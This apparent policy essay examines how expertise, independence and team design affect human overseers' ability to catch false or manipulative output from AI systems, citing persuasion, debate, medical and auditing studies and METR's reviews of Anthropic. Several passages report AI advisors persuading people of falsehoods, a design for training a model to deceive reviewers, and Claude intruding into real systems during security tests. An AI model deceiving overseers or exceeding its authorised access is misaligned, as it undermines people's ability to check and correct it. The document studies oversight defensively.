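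Advisors that flattered people were more likely to succeed, especially if they did so in their first message. The fraudsters in Pratkanis's "expert snare" used flattery too. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and an advisor may flatter people who already seem to be changing their minds. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was very persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

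The fourth experiment also included human advisors. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the language model 83% of the time and with a human advisor 65%. In the last conversation, human advisors won 65% of arguments for a true answer and only 33% for a false one. For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%. Human advisors did worst when they had to argue against a correct answer they had given themselves. An overseer who has learned to notice when colleagues are defending something they don't believe may find that skill much less useful with a language model.

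Because the researchers chose the questions and assigned the answers, these experiments tested whether people can resist an argument, but not whether they can resist an advisor that picks its falsehoods to suit them. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half the size it reaches on day ten. The answer is day nine, but the researchers sometimes assigned the advisor to argue for day five. In those conversations the language model gave up its position 54% of the time. Anyone can check the answer by halving once, so a manipulator free to choose would have lied about something else.

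### Judges who had to rely on the debaters

Earlier experiments on AI oversight deliberately kept the overseers ignorant, because the aim was to learn how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. One proposal was to have two systems debate in front of a human judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters were people who had read the stories and could show the judge short quotations. Because the stories were fiction, the judges couldn't rely on what they already knew.

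Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser had withheld the relevant evidence. Like some reviewers of AI systems, the judges could check only what they were shown. An opponent helped because it had also read the story and could point out what was missing. The judges also had the advantage of learning the right answer after each session.

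Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges who lacked the information they needed were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% in a simple baseline. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. But Jones and colleagues report that, in the same research, making a single adviser more persuasive reduced the advantage of arguing for the truth.

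Later experiments used real-world topics, on which judges already had beliefs. The judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) held differing views about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten scientific and technical topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a conversation with a single AI adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

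A judge with a false belief is in something like Bredius's position when he looked at the *Emmaus*, so it is encouraging that hearing the other side helped. But Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited people who weren't experts in the topics. We can therefore learn from the debate experiments how to help a judge who lacks knowledge, but very little about how expertise would have affected her judgment.

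### Doctors and convincing explanations

Evidence on real specialists comes mostly from medicine. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. An AI system classified each photograph and was right on 10 of every 12. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence. Others also saw a written explanation from a language model, or images meant to explain the answer.

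A wrong verdict alone lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, and one with a written explanation lowered it by 21.1. Right verdicts raised accuracy by 8.6 points alone and by 13.4 with an explanation. At those rates, lay people do better with the explanation than with the verdict alone if the system is right more than about 58% of the time. The explanations described faint features, such as a slight lack of symmetry in a harmless mole, as signs of cancer, but they rarely invented symptoms.

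The researchers gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong verdicts from the AI hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, whether or not they came with a written explanation. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people the explanation may become part of the evidence.

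This result is weak support for the view that expertise protects overseers, though that view may be right. Without help, the doctors' first choice of diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If they did equally badly on the photographs that the system got wrong, bad advice could have lowered their accuracy on those photographs by at most 11.5 percentage points, however gullible they were. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more.

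Comparing the doctors with 320 medical students on the same task avoids the difference in difficulty. After adjustment, the share of people who were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the system was right, was about 7 percentage points higher among the students. But this measure also counts people who ignored the system's wrong verdicts and then made their own mistakes, so the doctors' rate may have been lower partly because they knew more about dermatology.

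The doctors' resistance also seemed to depend on forming an opinion first. The share of deferential doctors was 19 points higher when they saw the system's verdict and written explanation before answering. That difference amounts to only three or four people, because the 153 doctors were spread over eight versions of the experiment. The order could still matter a great deal for overseers, who usually see the AI system's work before thinking about the problem themselves.

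Nobody chose these explanations to deceive. The language model justified whatever verdict it received, and the mistakes were the system's own. The trial in Pakistan came closer to manipulation, because the researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's suggestions. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions. If the errors had no effect on the others, the average loss of about 28 points on the faulty cases could mean a loss of about 40 points among the doctors who consulted them. The researchers planted clinically important errors, which weren't necessarily the ones these doctors were least able to check.

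Other recent experiments tested doctors without a comparison group of novices. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 cases with a language model that cited its sources. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the answers and citations were wrong. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to see a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with the reasoning behind it. This design can show whether reasoning makes specialists more accurate, but not whether they are harder to mislead than other people.

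When research on AI persuasion includes experts, they are often the persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared a language model with human persuaders, including elite debaters. The model changed people's opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online did, and by 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament did. Nobody seems to have run the reverse experiment, in which a language model tries to persuade specialists and novices of the same false claims about the specialists' subject.

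### An experiment that would settle it

Such an experiment could test two groups on each other's subjects, as McKenzie's study did with IT professionals and students. For example, pharmacists and tax accountants could both review reports on medication and on tax. Participants would agree beforehand to review material that might be partly deceptive, and the patients and taxpayers in the reports would be fictitious.

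Before the main test, the researchers would give each reviewer a list of claims, the usual reference works and a time limit, and record which claims the reviewer could check. This would replace the invented 70% and 20% with measured figures. In the main test, the reviewers would read reports containing some falsehoods scattered at random and others limited to claims they could not check. Half of the reviewers would see only the reports, and half could also question an AI system that defended every claim, true or false. Both groups would also review sound reports, so that the researchers could measure how much good work each group rejected.

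The most important measurement would be how often people accept false claims they can't check. If the true rates were 90% for experts and 60% for novices, showing one such claim to each of about 32 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 70% and 60%, it would take about 360 people per group.

If experts let through fewer falsehoods of both kinds, the scattered ones and the ones they can't check, then results on honest errors carry over, at least in direction. If experts do better on the scattered falsehoods but worse on the ones they can't check, a hospital that tests its reviewers on a system's ordinary mistakes could end up choosing the people most easily fooled by a manipulative system. If experts lose their advantage only when the system can argue, the hospital could keep its experts and have them decide before the system makes any argument.

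In a second round, the researchers could train one copy of the AI system on the pharmacists' results from the first round and another on the accountants', rewarding each copy for every falsehood a reviewer missed. They would then test both copies on new people from both professions. This would show whether the copy trained on pharmacists had improved more at deceiving new pharmacists than at deceiving accountants reading the same medication reports. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students became worse at judging programs after the model had learned from a rough imitation of their tests.

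## Insiders, outsiders or mixed teams

Nobody has run that experiment, and organisations have to appoint overseers anyway. They can choose insiders, outsiders or a mixed team, and how much those people should know about the subject is a separate decision. Suppose an AI company wants someone to review the safety tests of a new model. A university researcher who has studied such models for ten years is an outsider, but she may be as much of an expert as the engineer who trained this one. The objection that outsiders wouldn't understand the tests is no reason to reject her.

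### What insiders and outsiders bring

The best argument for insiders is that they see things nobody shows to outsiders. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees accounted for about 17%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. The average employee is probably no better than an auditor at finding fraud, but a large company has thousands of employees and only a handful of auditors, so some employee is usually close enough to notice it. Insiders also have context. An engineer knows which safety test fails one time in fifty for harmless reasons and which should never fail.

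But insiders have ties to the people whose work they review, like the SEC accountants who missed more errors when their old firm had done the audit. The company also pays insiders' salaries and can move them to another job.

Outsiders have less to lose by objecting, but only if they are independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The auditors worked for outside firms that the factories chose and paid, and they routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit,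 and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. It also tested the auditors' honesty more than their judgement, since many of them presumably knew their readings were false.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, a 2016 study by Short, Toffel and Hugill, comes closer to separating familiarity from skill. It covers nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands. Inspectors reported more violations when they had more training and experience, but fewer when they had inspected the same factory before. Factories may fix problems between visits, but they would do that whether or not the same inspector returned. Training and experience therefore seem to have helped inspectors find violations, while familiarity with a factory seems to have made them more lenient or less observant. Nobody had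 a list of the true violations, so some of the additional ones reported may have been false alarms.

Outsiders' main weakness is that they often can't tell what is missing. In the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, a single adviser often misled the judges by withholding evidence. A mixed team might combine insiders' access with outsiders' independence, and each group might catch what the other overlooks.

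### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose an insider misses 27% of an AI system's false outputs and an outsider misses 48%, the rates for the pipe engineer and the city accountant when falsehoods were scattered at random. The insider wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs and the outsider 20%. The company rejects an output if either reviewer objects.

The company could instead pair the insider with a colleague who trained in the same place and misses 80% of the false outputs that she misses. The colleague also wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs.

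| Reviewers | False outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One insider | 27% | 5% |
| Two insiders | 27% × 80% = 21.6% | 5% to 10% |
| Insider and independent outsider | 27% × 48% = 13% | 1 − (95% × 80%) = 24% |
| Insider and an outsider who defers to her | 27% | 5% |

The outsider is a much weaker reviewer than the insider, but she catches over half of the false outputs that the insider misses, while the second insider catches only a fifth of them. If the outsider defers whenever the insider disagrees with her, the pair catches no more than the insider would alone.

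The 13% depends on the two reviewers making unrelated mistakes. Some falsehoods are hard for everyone to spot, so the mixed pair would accept more of them. If the outsider missed everything the insider missed, the pair would be back at 27%.

The outsider's objections also block many good outputs. If 50 of every 1,000 outputs are false, adding her stops about 7 more false outputs but blocks about 180 more good ones, or roughly 26 for each false one. A hospital might accept that when checking drug doses, but a shop wouldn't when checking product descriptions.

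The insider could also become stricter by herself. Her sensitivity (d′) is about 2.3, and the mixed pair's is about 1.8. Under the standard signal detection model, if she objected to 24% of good outputs, as the pair does, she would miss only about 6% of false ones. So the company might do better by telling her to be more suspicious than by hiring the outsider. But this assumes that she has at least a slight doubt about most of the false outputs she currently accepts. If those outputs concern something she can't check, perhaps because a manipulative system placed them there for that reason, extra suspicion will only make her reject claims more or less at random, and she will need help from someone who knows different things.

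A third reviewer could reduce the number of good outputs rejected because of the outsider's objections. If the first two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, both will object to only 1% of good outputs, and they will disagree on another 23%. The company could reject the outputs that both object to and send the ones they disagree on to a third reviewer with more time.

### Do mixed groups get more right?

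The social scientist Scott Page has popularised an equation that explains when differences of opinion help. For any set of numerical estimates,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose an AI system will fail 20 times next month. Two insiders predict 10 and 12 failures, so their average is off by 9. An outsider who predicts 34 is further from the truth than either, but her average with the first insider is 22, which is off by only 2. But if she had predicted 2 failures, that average would have been off by 14. The equation holds for any numbers, so we can't use it to determine whether real outsiders err in the opposite direction from insiders.

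*Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), by Katherine Phillips, Katie Liljenquist and Margaret Neale, tested the effect of group membership when insiders and outsiders had almost the same knowledge. Groups of three students from the same fraternity or sorority tried to solve a murder mystery. After a few minutes, a fourth student joined them, either from their own house or from another one. Groups joined by an outsider named the right suspect 60% of the time, compared with 29% for groups joined by a fellow member. The groups with an outsider were also less confident in their answers and thought they had worked together less well. The outsiders had the same evidence as everyone else, so they seem to have improved the result by making the others examine disagreements more carefully.

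This was a small study of students, and research on real workplaces finds much weaker effects. *The Effects of Team Diversity on Team Outcomes* (Horwitz and Horwitz, 2007) pooled studies of teams and found that differences in expertise and job background were associated with slightly better performance, while demographic differences had no clear effect.

One reason for the small effects may be that people don't share what only they know. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) reviewed 65 studies of this problem. In a typical experiment, each group member gets some facts that everyone has and some that no one else has, and the group can find the best answer only by combining them. These groups spent most of their time on the facts they had in common, and they were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members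 all had every fact. An accountant on a panel of engineers may therefore never mention an odd invoice that only she noticed.

Financial auditing comes closest to combining subject experts with experts in deception, since audit firms also employ fraud specialists. Boritz, Kochetova-Kozloski and Robinson compared auditors with fraud specialists in a 2015 paper, *Are Fraud Specialists Relatively More Effective than Auditors at Modifying Audit Programs in the Presence of Fraud Risk?* They asked both groups to adapt an audit plan for a company that showed signs of fraud, and the specialists proposed more checks that weren't in the standard plan. Unusual checks are useful against a fraudster who has studied the usual ones. But the participants only planned audits, and the study didn't test whether a mixed team would catch a real fraud.

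Auditors may also fail to ask the specialists for help. *The Effect of the Strictness of Consultation Requirements on Fraud Consultation* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2012) found that auditors were more willing to consult a specialist when their firm's rules strictly required it than when they had more discretion.

### Deference to the senior person

Even when the right person speaks up, the rest of the team may not listen. In the 1950s, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave puzzles to American bomber crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. *Some Consequences of Power Differences on Decision Making in Permanent and Temporary Three-Man Groups* reports that crews nearly always adopted the right answer when the pilot had it, but much less often when the gunner did, even though being able to fly a plane doesn't help with puzzles.

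In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents involving mistakes by the crew. In 31 of them, one crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's mistake. The captain had been flying in more than 80% of the accidents, even though captains and first officers usually share the flying about equally. First officers may find it harder to correct a captain than the reverse. Captains may also take the controls more often in bad weather, which would explain some of the difference.

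A mixed team won't help much if everyone waits to hear what its senior member thinks. In an AI company, that person will usually be the insider who built the system or a famous outside expert. Bredius was an outsider to the museum that bought the *Emmaus*, and his colleagues still deferred to him.

### Recording judgements before discussion

The simplest remedy is to have each reviewer write down a decision before hearing anyone else's. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. Students who could see other people's answers gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but the group as a whole didn't become more accurate.

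Breast screening provides evidence from real work. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second may or may not know what the first decided. *Blinded Double Reading Yields a Higher Programme Sensitivity than Non-blinded Double Reading at Digital Screening Mammography*, a 2015 Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, compared the two arrangements. The programme found a larger share of cancers when the second radiologist didn't know the first's decision, but it also called back more women for further tests, much as the independent outsider in the example rejects more good outputs.

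The same precaution may help against the AI system itself. The doctors in Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment seemed to defer to the system less when they answered before seeing its verdict. An overseer can't always do this, because nobody can form an opinion about a 4,000-line program before reading it. But she can decide in advance which tests the program must pass, and run them before she reads the system's summary.

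### Planting false items

If real falsehoods are rare, reviewers get little practice at finding them and start to expect that everything is fine. For *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

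A follow-up paper in 2007, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people had become less willing to say they saw a tool, but no worse at telling tools from other objects. Short bursts of practice in which tools were common, with feedback after every answer, kept them alert in later periods when tools were rare and they got no feedback. Airports use a similar method, sometimes inserting an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag and then telling the screener whether she caught it.

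A company could plant false reports among an AI system's real ones and tell its overseers afterwards which they had missed. This would give the overseers some of the feedback their ordinary work lacks, and would show the company how often they miss false reports. It would probably change how readily they object more than how well they tell good reports from false ones, so the company should also count their objections to good reports.

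Planted items aren't a sure remedy. The hospital phishing trial used much the same method and barely reduced clicking. Overseers may pay more attention than hospital staff because checking is their job, but they may also learn to recognise the planted items by their style. If insiders write the false reports, they will leave out the kinds of falsehood that insiders never think of, so it would be better to ask an outsider to write some.

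### Moving inspectors around

Some regulators limit how long an inspector can stay in one place. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, where they can walk around and talk to the operators every day, but it moves them after at most seven years. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, replaces the lead examiner of a large bank about every five years.

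These rules rest mostly on common sense, but there is some evidence for them. Inspectors of supplier factories reported fewer violations at places they had visited before. In banking, state and federal examiners take turns at many American banks on a fixed schedule, so neither can choose the easier banks. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a 2014 study by Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. It also found that the states' leniency had more to do with concern for the local economy than with examiners hoping for jobs at the banks.

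The study shows that a second set of examiners can reveal the first set's leniency, but not how long one examiner should stay. Moving people also loses what they have learned, and a new inspector has to rely on the operators to explain the plant. For AI systems, which change within months, a seven-year limit would be far too long, but nobody has tested a shorter one. Overlapping two reviewers' terms would preserve more knowledge than replacing both at once.

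### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's rules on human oversight require competence but not independence. Article 14 covers the design of high-risk systems, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An organisation could comply by appointing an insider, an outsider or both.

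The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Users of these systems generally can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Requiring separate checks rules out a second person who just signs under the first, but the two could still be colleagues with the same training, like the two insiders in the table.

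The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Outside reviewers at AI companies

For reviews of the most advanced models, companies have instead invited outsiders in. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has worked mainly with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act against people's wishes in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, so it used both insiders and outsiders but kept their conclusions separate.

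The separation was less complete in early 2026, when METR reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR received, among other things, an unredacted version of the report, answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of the internal review (METR, 2026). The answers gave METR context it couldn't have got from outside. The draft was riskier to share, because reviewers who read it before reaching their own conclusions would no longer be giving an independent second opinion.

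METR's October 2026 review shows how limited access constrains an outside reviewer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

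The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because of its models' limited capabilities rather than its safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even this limited access changed the outsiders' views, but they could judge only the examples that insiders had chosen to write down.

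Anthropic has since given METR more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have "employee-like access", and said that evaluators need both expertise and independence, including holding no shares in the company. The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether the missing information mattered.

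Outside reviewers can be useful even before they review anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff discovered in August while collecting material for METR, and that these contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Insiders found the fourth incident, but they might not have looked again if they hadn't been preparing files for an outside reviewer.

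Critics doubt that METR is enough of an outsider. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre alongside some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it isn't too friendly, but they can't show what a less connected reviewer would have found. The complaint about access is harder to answer, because a reviewer who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to soften its criticism.

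### Government evaluators inside companies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank, unlike an AI company, can't dismiss its supervisors. The SAFE AI Act, a draft American law, would bring AI evaluators closer to the position of bank supervisors. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November 2026, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that it "brings in an outside set of eyes". They released a draft of the full text on 2 December.

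*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed too dangerous. Two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, and Congress hasn't passed any of the three bills. Meanwhile, the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

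Government evaluators working inside a company would be outsiders with an insider's view, and the company couldn't end their access because it disliked their conclusions. But after two years alongside its staff, they might come to see things as the company does, so there is a strong case for rotating them. They could also miss problems despite being on site. Federal inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a hole almost all the way through the steel lid of its reactor vessel. The plant's workers discovered the hole in 2002.

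California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, divides the work differently. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This uses insiders' knowledge well, but it has the same weakness as METR's October review, because the verifiers start with evidence that the company selected.

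### Which reviewers suit which task

For routine work in which mistakes are common and unintended, such as checking an AI system's drug doses or invoices, a hospital or company should usually choose the person who knows the subject best. That person can be an insider if she has no ties to the people who built the system. The medical experiments moderately support this choice, since experienced doctors were usually right more often than less experienced ones when the advice was wrong. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind will help little, and planting errors and giving the reviewer feedback is probably a better use of the money.

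Outside experts should review decisions in which the organisation has a stake, such as whether a model is safe enough to release. They should choose what to examine, and the organisation shouldn't be able to dismiss them. The evidence that ties and payment distort judgement is the strongest of all, because it includes a field experiment and large studies of real reviews. But it comes from accounting, patents and pollution, and nobody has measured the effect among reviewers of AI systems.

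If the AI system might be trying to mislead people, a mixed team is the best choice. It should include someone who knows the subject, someone who knows how such systems deceive and someone from outside the company, though one person may fill two of these roles. Each member should record a decision before they talk. This advice rests mainly on experiments with students and on the calculation that people with different blind spots are less likely to all miss the same falsehood. An organisation that follows it should therefore also test whether its reviewers miss different things, by giving them the same planted falsehoods separately and counting how many they all miss.

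In an emergency, such as an AI agent deleting customer records, the company needs someone who can stop the agent within a minute, and that will almost always be an insider. She shouldn't have to wait for a committee, but an outsider can review her decision the next day. The agent can stay off until they both agree to restart it.

Some checks are simple enough for almost anyone to do, such as the phone call that would have exposed Madoff. A clerk can confirm that an AI system's test results match the original log files. An outsider should do this kind of checking and should get the files directly from the computer that stores them, rather than from the team whose work she is checking.
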